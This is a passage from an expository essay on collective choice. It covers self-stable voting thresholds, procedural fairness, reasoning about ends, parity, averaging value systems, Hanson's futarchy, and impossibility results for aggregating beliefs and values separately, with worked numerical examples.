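| 4 | Four | Lower it to 3 |
| 5 | All five | Lower it |

Whatever the threshold, enough members want to change it. The group can avoid this by adopting a *constitution* with one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. For example, if ordinary decisions require two votes and amendments require three, only two members would want to raise the ordinary threshold, too few to change it.

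Barberà and Jackson proved that every group has a self-stable constitution. Simple majority rule for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for amendments, is always self-stable. Simple majority rule maximises the members' total expected satisfaction, so no other threshold can make them all better off.

A constitution is vulnerable if amending it takes fewer votes than passing a measure under it. In California, certain school bond and tax measures once needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55%, with 53.4% in favor.

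Self-stability is easier to achieve than self-selectivity, partly because the existing rule stays in place unless enough people agree on a replacement. The self-stability model also concerns uncertain future choices between two options, whereas Koray's theorem concerns known rankings of three or more. Majority cycles cannot arise with only two options, so the model does not show how to resolve them.

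The model is a better guide to how long a charter's rules will last than to whether they are good, and Barberà and Jackson say they do not aim to rank constitutions by merit. A unanimity requirement would protect a charter that subordinated a minority as firmly as it would protect a just one. The model also assumes that people are uncertain which side they will be on in future votes. If everyone already knows, and one threshold governs all votes, people who lack the votes to change the charter also lack the votes to lower the threshold. A town whose citizens have firm views about liberty and equality may be in this position.

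### Valuing a rule for its fairness

These results assume that people judge rules by their outcomes, and some evidence supports this. In *Citizens' preferences about voting rules*, Blais, Laslier and colleagues invited people to vote online under four different rules during the 2012 French presidential election. Participants preferred the rules that helped their favourite candidate.

People can also look beyond their own gains. In *Choosing an Electoral Rule*, Bol, Blais and colleagues (2023) had 252 participants vote under plurality and under *approval voting*, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The experimenters assigned each participant a position and paid them more the closer the winner was to it. Participants then chose a rule for further elections. When approval voting had distributed the earnings more equally, people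 with egalitarian views were more likely to choose it, even if they knew their own position.

However, egalitarians did not favour approval voting when the two rules had produced similar results. Bol and colleagues conclude that egalitarians cared about the fairness of the outcome rather than of the procedure. The experiment is therefore evidence that people do not choose rules purely out of self-interest, but it does not show that they judge rules by anything other than results.

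Still, a person may reasonably value a procedure for its own sake. Koray and Slinko mention the economist Nicolas Houy's point that someone might object to dictatorship on ethical grounds even when it would benefit her. In the first five-citizen example, suppose one of the citizens who put liberty first thinks the Borda count is fairer than plurality. She votes for it even though she knows it will choose equality. The Borda count now has three supporters out of five, so it selects itself.

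Koray's theorem does not apply here, because citizens no longer rank the rules as they rank the results. But this does not make any rule reliably self-selective. Even Ana's dictatorship would not select itself if Ana thought dictatorship was wrong.

Dietrich, in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, proposes using such judgements without a vote on rules. Each person names the rule she thinks is right, and the group adopts the option that the most people's rules would choose, so people who name different rules can still support the same result. In the example, three citizens name the Borda count and two name plurality, so the town puts equality first.

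Dietrich acknowledges that the method is easy to manipulate, because a citizen can name whichever rule favours her preferred value. His defence of it also does not cover choices between whole rankings, so the method might help the town name a leading value but not order all three. He also assumes that a group's own views about procedure should determine how it decides, which a critic could challenge by asking who chose that assumption.

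### Where the regress can end

In the first five-citizen example, plurality and the Borda count select different values, but both select plurality as the rule. If those two rules are the only options, the town gains nothing from voting on how to choose between them, because liberty wins either way. But with the 19 citizens, each rule selects itself at every level.

Groups usually stop much earlier. In 2010, specialists at a workshop in Normandy voted on which of 18 rules was best for electing a town's mayor. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) reports that they used approval voting for this, without first voting on whether to, because somebody suggested it and nobody proposed anything else. Approval voting also won, with the support of 15 of the 22 voters, while plurality received no votes.

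The regress would be vicious if a group could use a rule only after voting to adopt it, because then no group could ever make its first decision. The workshop shows that acceptance can be enough to get started, but an accepted rule is not necessarily justified. Dietrich distinguishes agreeing to use a procedure from agreeing that it is right, and people may accept a rule because they are tired of arguing or see no better option.

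If Carla asks why she should respect a charter adopted in this way, the town can reply that she had a chance to object, but that would not satisfy someone who moved there later. It would do better to justify the rule itself, for instance by saying that it gives every citizen an equal say. But this appeals to a kind of equality, and the town is still deciding what place equality should have in the charter. A town therefore cannot justify all its values by voting on them. To justify the vote, it must already have at least one value commitment, a settled decision to treat something as mattering, though it may later revise that commitment.

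## Optimising an outcome and settling what counts as better

Good advice can help a town pursue its value commitments well, but deciding what to pursue is a separate task. To *optimise* is to choose an option that ranks at least as high as any other in a given ranking, while *settling* a value means fixing the ranking itself.

### One budget, two best plans

Suppose two towns each have $1 million to divide between street patrols, which make residents safer, and legal aid, which protects their liberty by preventing wrongful detentions. Both towns accept the same forecasts. The last three columns show each plan's total benefit if preventing one wrongful detention counts as much as preventing one, two or three assaults.

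| Plan | Patrols | Legal aid | Assaults prevented | Detentions prevented | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $800,000 | $200,000 | 40 | 6 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| B | $500,000 | $500,000 | 30 | 14 | 44 | 58 | 72 |
| C | $200,000 | $800,000 | 14 | 20 | 34 | 54 | 74 |

The first town thinks a wrongful detention is as bad as an assault, so it chooses plan A. The second thinks a detention is three times as bad, so it chooses plan C. Both have optimised perfectly, and better forecasts would not necessarily make them agree. Optimising does rule out some plans. If a wasteful plan prevented only 25 assaults and 10 detentions, plan B would be better on both measures, and no town that cared about safety and liberty should choose the wasteful plan.

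A council might choose the first plan it finds that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. *Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz 1992) defends this approach, called *satisficing*. It can be sensible when searching takes a lot of time or money, or when the probabilities are guesswork. But the council still needs a standard for "good enough". If it insists on preventing 35 assaults, only plan A will do, and if it insists on preventing 18 detentions, only plan C will.

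### Hume's denial

David Hume wrote in 1739 that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He added that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On this view, the towns can use reason to correct their false beliefs and find the plan that serves their aims, but not to determine how much a detention matters compared with an assault.

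Some of Hume's followers allow more criticism than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes a holistic version of Hume's view, on which a person can criticise one desire because it frustrates others that matter more to her. The second town might find that its spending on legal aid leaves too little for other things it cares about more. But beyond such conflicts, this version gives the town no way to test its aims as a whole.

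Hume's followers usually accept one norm, that people should take the necessary means to their ends. According to the encyclopedia, this norm is supposed to apply to people whether or not they want to follow it. If a scientific view of the world rules out objective standards for ends, it is hard to see why it would allow this norm. Hume himself may have been sceptical about all forms of practical reason.

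Another objection is that a means seems worth taking only if its end is worth achieving. One reply is that the norm requires only coherence, so a person may either take the means or give up the end. This answers the objection, but it doesn't help the two towns choose between their aims.

### Making ends more specific

Other philosophers deny that people must take their ends as given. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Aurel Kolnai held in 1962 that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. The budget makes this view plausible, because once a town has decided how much a detention matters compared with an assault, only forecasting and arithmetic remain. The harder decision is whether preventing more assaults is worth leaving more people wrongly locked up.

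In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) finds two kinds of reasoning about ends in Aristotle. One is to look for something that will cause the end, as a drug relieves pain. The other is to ask what achieving the end would consist in. For example, someone who wants an interesting holiday must work out what would count as one before she can book it. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle treats this second task as partly intellectual, so a person can do it well or badly.

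Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls this second kind of reasoning *specification* and distinguishes it from finding means and from deducing what to do from a rule. Specification is possible because the norms people start with need not be strictly universal. A commitment to liberty, for instance, need not forbid every restriction. Suppose a council decides that liberty requires at least that nobody be held for more than a day without seeing a lawyer, and that guaranteeing this costs $500,000. This rules out plan A. If the council also thinks that any further money would do more good on patrols, it will choose plan B without fixing an exchange rate between assaults and detentions.

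A specification could still be arbitrary. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes choosing the one that makes all of a person's ends fit together best. This does not require deriving everything from a few general principles. Garver's review of Richardson's book, *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, quotes him as saying that some of people's firmest judgements are quite concrete. For example, a council may be surer that holding an innocent man for a month is wrong than it is of any ratio between safety and liberty, so it can reject a ratio that would permit the detention.

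Garver finds this convincing but thinks Richardson is wrong to treat the obstacles to reasoning about ends as philosophers' inventions. He suggests that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick denied such reasoning was possible partly to spare people from defending their ways of life in public. Others may fear that if an end rests on argument, a better argument could later overturn it. A town might similarly put liberty in its charter to keep it out of every year's budget debate.

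Fit is also a kind of coherence, so a town with vile ends might fit them together very well. Specification can correct hasty or confused aims, but two towns that start with different ends may both reason well and still choose different plans.

### Choosing an end for a further purpose

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) argues that a person can rationally choose even an end that she will pursue purely for its own sake. In his example, Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career, chooses surgery and comes to value it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls settling on a career a *maieutic end*, from the Greek for midwifery, because Kate achieves it by acquiring another end.

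The argument depends on distinguishing reasons for choosing an end from reasons for pursuing it. Kate chose surgery to have a career, but that need not be why she operates on patients. If she had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to continue when she stopped caring about prestige. But her aim was to settle on a career, and once she has done so, her new end no longer depends on that aim.

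Schmidtz then justifies maieutic ends by arguing that they help people find something to live for. This strengthens their will to survive, and surviving allows them to pursue what they have found. He accepts that this argument is circular but thinks the circle is harmless, because each link is an empirical claim. He compares the survival instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket needs only for takeoff.

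The psychologist Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, proposes a similar process. In his model, the brain selects an ultimate value because it seems the best way to obtain basic rewards, such as food and esteem, and then pursues it as an end in itself. In his example, Alexander the Great chooses conquest over philosophy and luxury, and pursues it even in his palace, where luxury would be more rewarding. If Rigoli is right, people settle their ultimate values by optimising according to a more basic ranking. The model explains how people come to have their values, but it does not show that those values are good.

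A town can have a maieutic end too. It needs some settled priority to pass budgets and end years of argument, and its children may grow up valuing that priority for its own sake. But putting liberty, equality or security first might end the argument equally well. Schmidtz notes that unchosen ends, such as survival and being good at what one does, can help people compare new ones. Even so, his argument gives the town a better reason to settle on some value than to settle on liberty in particular. It also supports adopting an aim rather than believing a value judgement, since the peace that a charter would bring is no evidence that liberty matters more than security.

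### Parity and commitment

Suppose a council has studied plans B and C at length and thinks neither is better. If they were equally good, a small improvement to C, such as preventing one more assault, would make it better than B. Yet the council may reasonably think the improved C would still not be better than B. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argued that options in such cases can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

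To show that such options are comparable, Chang asked whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the more creative artist. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Chang then imagined a series of sculptors from the bad one to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the one before. She argued that one small improvement cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo. A critic can reply that many small differences can add up to a large one, as the grains of sugar did in the row of coffee cups. Other philosophers explain such cases by saying that "better" is vague.

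In later work, Chang argued that a person facing options on a par can either drift into one or commit to it. Someone who commits puts her will behind an option and so gives herself a new reason to favour it. If a council can do the same for its town, committing to liberty would give it a reason to favour legal aid next year as well. Drifting into plan C or drawing lots would give it no such reason.

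The usual objection to the view that commitment creates reasons is that it would seem to allow bootstrapping, in which people give themselves reasons for wicked projects just by adopting them. In *Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Joseph Raz denies that adopting a goal provides a reason at all, although he thinks that having worthwhile goals can affect the reasons people have.

Chang answers that commitment creates reasons only when a person's other reasons have failed to settle the matter. A council therefore cannot make a wicked plan right by committing to it. This deals with the worst cases. But a council that can create a reason at will can presumably also cancel it at will, so it is unclear how firmly the reason binds it.

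There is also a simpler explanation of why the council should stick to its choice. Once it has adopted plan C, it hires lawyers and residents begin to rely on them. These are ordinary reasons to continue, and the council would have them even if it had chosen the plan by drawing lots. To show that commitment itself matters, Chang needs a case in which the council has committed but nothing else has changed. In such a case, it is much less obvious that the council has gained a reason to continue.

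### Why a list of values is not yet an objective

Two towns could both write "safety, liberty and equality" in their charters and still rank plans differently. A town that tried to derive a ranking from its list would face a problem much like Ana, Ben and Carla's, with values in place of citizens. Ranking the plans by each value can produce a majority cycle. Hurley's point that each value can yield only one ranking of given plans may keep Arrow's theorem from applying, but it does not settle what the town should do about a cycle.

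More information than rankings can help here, as it did with citizens, but values may supply different kinds of information. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, distinguish three common scales:

- An *ordinal* scale gives only an order.
- An *interval* scale also allows comparisons between differences, as Celsius does for temperature.
- A *ratio* scale has a true zero as well, so that one thing can have twice as much as another, as with length.

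The number of assaults prevented is on a ratio scale, but a town may only be able to say which plan leaves its residents freer, not how much freer.

One way to combine such values is to reduce the assault figures to a ranking, but this would ignore whether plan C prevents one assault fewer than plan A or 26 fewer. Another is to give each plan a Borda score for liberty, but such scores are arbitrary. Hedden and Nebel see problems with both methods.

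Hedden and Nebel also discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya, which shows that no rule for combining values on different types of scale meets a set of plausible conditions. The theorem is distinct from Arrow's, though it too requires the rule to accept every profile and satisfy versions of Pareto and independence. They reply that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of how measurement limits aggregation. Their reply leaves many methods available, but they recommend none in particular and suspect that no single method suits every concept.

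Even if every value has a numerical score, the town must decide how to combine the scores. The legal scholar Chapman (2010) proves in *Preference, Pluralism, and Proportionality* that some simple conditions lead to adding them up. His worked example concerns gains and losses to people, but it can be restated for three equally important values. The conditions are that rankings are transitive, that swapping scores between values makes no difference, that only the sizes of gains and losses matter, and that a plan is better if it does better on one value and no worse on the others. Suppose one plan scores (1, 3, 3) and another (4, 1, 1), and that the first plan, which has the higher total, is not better.

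1. The second plan is as good as (1, 1, 4), which has the same scores in a different order. So (1, 3, 3) is not better than (1, 1, 4).
2. Taking two points from the third value in both plans leaves the differences unchanged. So (1, 3, 1) is not better than (1, 1, 2).
3. (1, 3, 1) is as good as (1, 1, 3), so (1, 1, 3) is not better than (1, 1, 2).

But (1, 1, 3) does better on the third value and equally well on the others, so it must be better. So the supposition is false, and the plan with the higher total is better.

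Chapman prefers to multiply scores, a method that the mathematician John Nash proposed, because he thinks it does more justice to very different kinds of values. In the budget example, multiplying assaults prevented by detentions prevented gives plan A 240, plan B 420 and plan C 280. Plan B wins, and it would still win if the council counted every detention three times. The method therefore needs no exchange rate, but it does need a zero point. If the council also counts 20 detentions that existing safeguards already prevent, plan A wins with 1,040 to plan B's 1,020. The council also can't tell from the list of values whether to count them.

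### Whether averaging values is worse than choosing one set

A group could instead average its members' value systems or adopt one member's entire system, and Phil Goetz argued that averaging is worse. He was responding to proposals to give an artificial intelligence the average of humanity's values, but his argument applies to any group.

In his model, a person holds each value *i* with a strength *v<sub>i</sub>* from 0 to 1. For each pair of values, a number *w<sub>ij</sub>* from −1 to 1 records how far the two recommend the same actions. The *internal conflict* of a value system is

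−Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*,

where the sum covers every pair of values. A lower number means less conflict. The averaged system gives each value its average strength among the members.

Goetz compares the averaged system with a random patchwork, in which each value's strength comes from a member picked at random. Because the picks are independent, the expected product of two strengths is the product of their averages, so the patchwork's expected conflict equals the averaged system's conflict. But a person's values presumably conflict less than a random patchwork's, because people tend to revise values that clash. If so, the averaged system has more conflict than the members' own systems have on average.

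For example, suppose liberty and prosperity support each other (+1), as do prosperity and security (+1), while liberty and security conflict (−1).

| Value system | Liberty | Prosperity | Security | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Carla's | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | ½ | 1 | ½ | −0.75 |
| Average, with liberty raised | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |

The last row illustrates Goetz's second complaint, that averaged systems are unstable. Someone who adopted the average could reduce her internal conflict by moving away from it.

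The mathematics is sound. Averaging increases conflict whenever, on balance, the same people tend to hold values that support each other. It is much less clear that low conflict is desirable. A shopper who wants a loaf to be both large and cheap has conflicting values in Goetz's sense, but she has no reason to give up either. A town that cared only about liberty and security could reduce its internal conflict by ceasing to care about liberty. A fanatic who held three values at full strength, each fully supporting the other two, would have a conflict score of −3, much lower than Ana's or Carla's. Goetz grants that more consistency is not always better, but he thinks a method is worrying if it reliably produces less consistency than people naturally have.

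A set of values without conflicts can also be a sign of bias. People who favour more patrols may play down wrongful detentions, and their opponents may play down assaults. Averaging their views restores the conflict between preventing one harm and preventing the other, and the result may be closer to the truth.

Goetz notes that averaging the predictions of several computer models usually works better than relying on one of them. He thinks values are different because the models all serve the same goal, whereas people with different values have different goals. Whether he is right depends on what value judgements are. If Ana and Carla are both trying to judge how much liberty really matters, they share a goal, and averaging may cancel some of their errors. If they are only reporting what they want, there are no such errors to cancel.

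The alternative is to choose one member's system, but that also leaves open whose to choose. If the group chose the system with the least conflict, it might end up with the fanatic's.

### Who commits when a group does

Suppose the town council decides to count one detention as equal to two assaults, and therefore adopts plan B. Carla, who thinks security matters most, votes against. Philosophers disagree about whether the town has committed itself to a value, and whether Carla has too.

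According to the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, a group holds a value when its members have a *joint commitment* to uphold it as a body. Each member openly expresses readiness to join, and everyone knows the others have done so. No member can then withdraw alone, and the others may rebuke anyone who acts against the value. Members need not hold the value personally, so Carla could be bound while saying she personally disagrees. But if she openly refused to join, she is not bound unless she had already agreed to accept the council's decisions.

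Humanity does not seem to meet Gilbert's conditions, since most people have never expressed readiness to join everyone else in upholding a ranking of values. In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, Sandberg (2025) suggests that a collective subject may not need explicit agreement. He reasons that human civilisation could hardly be a collective subject if agreement were required, because nobody can choose not to take part in civilisation. But dropping the requirement makes it harder to explain why a dissenter would be bound by the ranking, since she has done nothing to commit herself to it.

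Michael Bratman bases shared values on individual intentions. Members have a *shared policy* when each intends that the group give something a certain weight in its joint decisions, their intentions support one another, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Their reasons may differ. Ana might accept the two-to-one ratio because she thinks it is right, and Carla because she thinks it is a workable compromise. If Carla merely puts up with the ratio, only the others share the policy. Unlike Gilbert, Bratman does not think that sharing a policy is enough to create an obligation, although Carla may have ordinary moral reasons not to let the others down. He developed his account for small groups whose members can respond to one another's intentions, which a few dozen governments might be able to do but billions of people cannot.

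For List and Pettit, whether the town has a value depends on whether it is organised as a group agent. A group agent's position can differ from what most of its members think, as the discursive dilemma showed. Carla's dissent therefore does not prevent the town from having a value, just as a dissenting judge does not prevent a court from reaching a verdict. This account suits a town that has to pass a budget every year. But the town's having an aim does not show that Carla shares it or has a reason to promote it.

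Humanity has no council to make decisions for it. Sandberg argues that an autonomous agent must control its actions through rational reflection, and he questions whether humanity can currently do this, because its institutions have too little control over what states do. He cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as signs that humanity might one day become such an agent. Both treaties commit governments to fairly specific actions, which governments can accept without agreeing on whether liberty matters more than security. To commit itself to an answer to that question, humanity would need institutions that could apply the answer in many countries and keep applying it when governments changed.

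## Voting on values and leaving the facts to experts

A town that has settled its values must still find policies that serve them, and most citizens know little about policing or legal aid. A natural plan is for citizens to vote on what they want and for experts or markets to determine how to get it.

### Hanson's futarchy

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) proposed a form of government he calls *futarchy*. Elected representatives define a numerical measure of national welfare, and speculators bet on which policies will raise it. When market prices clearly indicate that a policy would raise expected welfare, it becomes law.

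Suppose the town scores its welfare from 0 to 100 and is considering a legal aid plan. Traders deal in two assets, "adopt" and "reject", which each pay $1 per point of welfare recorded three years later. Trades in the "adopt" asset are cancelled and refunded if the town rejects the plan, and trades in the "reject" asset are cancelled and refunded if the town adopts it. If "adopt" sells for $62 and "reject" for $58, traders expect welfare to be four points higher with the plan, so the town adopts it. Anyone who thinks $62 is too low can expect to profit by buying, which gives well-informed people a reason to trade. But the four-point difference may not be the plan's effect. If the plan were more likely to pass in a prosperous year, the "adopt" price would be higher even if legal aid did nothing.

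Hanson assumes that democracies fail largely because they make poor use of available information, and that speculative markets are the best general institutions for gathering it. He cites markets that predicted US presidential elections better than major opinion polls did 451 times out of 596, and markets that predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's own forecasts did six times out of eight. He knew of no study that directly compared markets with academic-style institutions. He also assumes that people can tell afterwards whether a nation is rich and happy or poor and miserable. Judging this is harder than counting votes or printer sales, because citizens may disagree about whether a town that scores 62 is really better off than one that scores 58.

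The measure can include happiness, inequality, health and leisure as well as income. In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, Hanson says the system could produce anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state, depending on what voters want and what speculators think would achieve it. But somebody has to choose how much weight each part of the measure gets. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he wanted to reform how democracy gathers information but "leave the value part alone". Futarchy therefore can't get Ana, Ben and Carla out of their majority cycle, and can help them only once they have agreed on a measure.

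### The impossibility of separate aggregation

Suppose they do agree on one. In the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, a person has *probabilities*, which express her beliefs, and *utilities*, which are numbers for how good she thinks each outcome would be. She chooses the option with the highest expected utility, the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked whether a group could do the same. They made these assumptions:

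- The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on its members' utilities.
- If all the members hold the same belief, so does the group.
- The group's choice is always Pareto-optimal, so it never chooses an option when every member prefers another.

They proved that the only way to combine beliefs is then to adopt the beliefs of one member, whatever the others think.

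Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result by another route. He assumed that the members and the group all satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, which imply that each maximises expected utility. If the members' beliefs and utilities are varied enough, meaning roughly that no member's probabilities or utilities are a mixture of the others', weak Pareto makes one member a dictator over the group's probabilities or its utilities. Under strong Pareto, no group ranking is then possible. Without this variety, some non-dictatorial solutions may exist.

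### A duel that both sides want

The case of the two overconfident duellists shows where the conflict comes from. It adapts an example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), in which losing the duel lowers a man's utility by 5 and each man is at least 85% sure he will win. In this version, losing lowers it by 2 and each man is 90% sure he will win.

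| | Albert wins | No duel | Victor wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert's utility | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Victor's utility | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Each man expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 from the duel, so both prefer fighting to staying at home. Weak Pareto requires the group to prefer the duel too. But the two men's utilities add up to −1 whoever wins, so their expected utilities also add up to −1 whatever single probability the group assigns to Albert winning. A group that gives the men equal weight must rank the duel below no duel.

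Unequal weights let the group favour the duel only if one man has more than two-thirds of the total weight. If losing costs 8.9, each man still expects a small gain (0.9 − 0.89 = 0.01) and wants to fight. But if the group's probability that Albert wins must lie between the men's own estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, the group can favour the duel only by giving one man more than 99.8% of the weight and adopting a probability close to his. As the cost of losing approaches 9, the weight required approaches 100%, so respecting both men's wish to fight effectively makes one of them a dictator.

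### Spurious unanimity

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the group has no reason to respect a wish of this kind. He calls unanimity *spurious* when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. A social observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and a bare preference is not a reason. The observer must therefore look to the members' own reasons, and the duellists' reasons contradict each other. Their agreement is therefore no argument for the duel, though this does not show that the duel is wrong.

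In Mongin's main example, a poor country with old traditions is considering a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some residents want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. Others want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Everyone favours the bridge, but an international organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to pay for it.

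The same can happen when a group chooses a voting rule. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Both sides back a two-thirds rule because each expects to win under it.

Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the destruction and put up with the comfort, while sentimentalists do the reverse. Mongin thinks their agreement is no reason to build the bridge in this case either. This is harder to accept, because nobody is mistaken about the facts and both groups want the bridge on balance. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, note that tastes, unlike beliefs, cannot be wrong. If the cynics and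 sentimentalists are expressing tastes, the bridge looks like an ordinary compromise. If they are making value judgements, at least one group is wrong about whether the old way of life is worth keeping, and the case is more like the duel.

### Respecting unanimity only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the Pareto condition to options for which all members agree on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of their utilities. Ruling out negative weights and dictators requires further conditions. The group can then combine values and beliefs separately, as the plan requires. With equal weights, it gives each duellist a 50% chance of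 winning and ranks the duel below no duel.

The drawback is that the group may overrule all its members, even on ordinary policies. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* gives an example with two policies, X and Y, whose results depend on which of two possible states the world is in.

| | Probability of state 1 | X in state 1 | X in state 2 | Y in state 1 | Y in state 2 | Expected from X | Expected from Y |
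|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 0.45 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer Y, but averaging their probabilities and utilities gives X the higher expected utility. Futarchy could likewise make X law against both their preferences if the welfare measure averaged their utilities and the market put the probability of state 1 at 0.45.

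However, if Alice and Bob adopted 0.45 as their own probability, both would prefer X, Alice by 6.15 to 3.75 and Bob by 5.85 to 5.15. The case for overruling them therefore depends on whether the market's estimate is better than theirs. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a test that does not depend on whose estimate is better. Under this test, a unanimous preference counts only if each person would still hold it after adopting anyone else's probabilities while keeping her own utilities. The preference for Y fails because Alice would prefer X if she shared Bob's beliefs, and Bob would prefer X if he shared hers.

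Metschl doubts that such tests settle the matter, because people may insist on their common choice even when they know their reasons conflict. Their complaint would be strongest where the policy affects only them, as with Nehring's partners, who were investing their own money.

### Why beliefs should not simply be averaged

Even a unanimous belief can mislead a group. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Anyone who drew white answers 10%, because the number is even only if the other person drew white too. If both answer 10%, their average is also 10%. But the observer can infer from their answers that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

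*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection, that the restricted Pareto condition can require a group to go against what all its members would prefer if they pooled their private information. An earlier version, *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), points out that forming collective beliefs is an epistemic problem and combining utilities is an ethical one, so there is no reason to expect one theorem to solve both.

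This favours Hanson's markets over plain averaging. If the first person bets at 10%, the second can see the price, work out that both balls were white, and push the price towards 100%.

Averaging also gives inconsistent results when new evidence arrives. Suppose Ana thinks a forecast is 90% likely to be true and Ben thinks 10%, and they then find evidence that is twice as likely if the forecast is true. Ana should move to about 95% and Ben to 18%, so their average rises from 50% to 56%. But if they averaged first and then updated the group's 50% on the evidence, they would reach 67%. Dietrich (2021) proves in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a group that updates rationally, and meets minimal Pareto and continuity conditions, must combine its members' values linearly but their beliefs geometrically. If Ana and Ben take the geometric mean of their odds, they reach 67% whether they combine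 their beliefs before or after updating on the evidence.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A group might also avoid the problem by leaving some options unranked. Members may regard a range of probabilities as plausible, and rank one option above another only if it does better throughout that range. Earlier work showed that a group can then respect unanimity without ignoring anyone if at least one set of probabilities is plausible to every member. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this is not enough when plausibility comes in degrees and each person cares about something that the others do not. The group must then ignore someone unless all its members share a *most* plausible set of probabilities, so even a slight difference between their best guesses is enough to cause the problem.

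In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) find spurious unanimity even among people with the same range of beliefs. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think the probability of a certain state lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give Ann 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and would give Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann's expected gain from the reform is 10 if the probability is 0.8, and Bob's is 10 if it is 0.2.

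The members' utilities from the reform always add up to −40, so a group that weighs them equally must favour the status quo, even though no member is willing to say that it is better. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if a group respects this kind of shared reluctance, one person is generally a dictator over the group's utilities, unless everyone whose utilities count holds the same single set of probabilities. The problem disappears if the group respects the reluctance only when people's tastes agree.

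*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) replaces the Pareto condition with a requirement that society defer to a person when only that person's outcome is at stake. A version of this requirement for people with different beliefs again leads to a weighted sum of utilities and a combination of beliefs. But the sum includes only what people want for themselves, and their concern for others can affect only how much weight each person gets. That suits a choice between pension plans better than the choice of a charter, because if Ana wants liberty for everyone, the sum would leave out most of what she wants.

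### Whether values can come before facts

In *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (Marginal Revolution, 2007), the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that "values and beliefs can be so easily separated". Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he had never said separating them was easy. The plan requires voters to say what they want before they know what they will have to give up for it. Four cases show how well this can work.

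Suppose the town votes to put liberty before everything else, then learns that preventing the last wrongful detention each year would take the whole police budget. Most citizens would probably drop the absolute priority. Their values may not have changed, since they may always have been willing to trade some liberty for safety. A better vote would have been on how many assaults they would accept to prevent one wrongful detention, since that ratio can stay the same whatever the plans cost.

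Suppose the town's measure counts assaults and wrongful detentions, and traders correctly predict that street cameras will reduce both. After the cameras go up, residents find that they hate being watched. The measure did not include privacy because nobody had thought about it. The representatives can add it, but traders who expect such additions must predict what people will come to value as well as what policies will do. If the town instead settles all bets by the old measure, market prices will still favor cameras.

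Carla's case is less clear. She votes for a measure that gives security great weight, and then the police wrongly hold her brother for a month. She now thinks detention is much worse than she did before. Her new judgement is better informed if she has learned what detention is like, but her old one was fairer if she is just partial to her brother. A second vote would record her change of mind but would not show which explanation was right.

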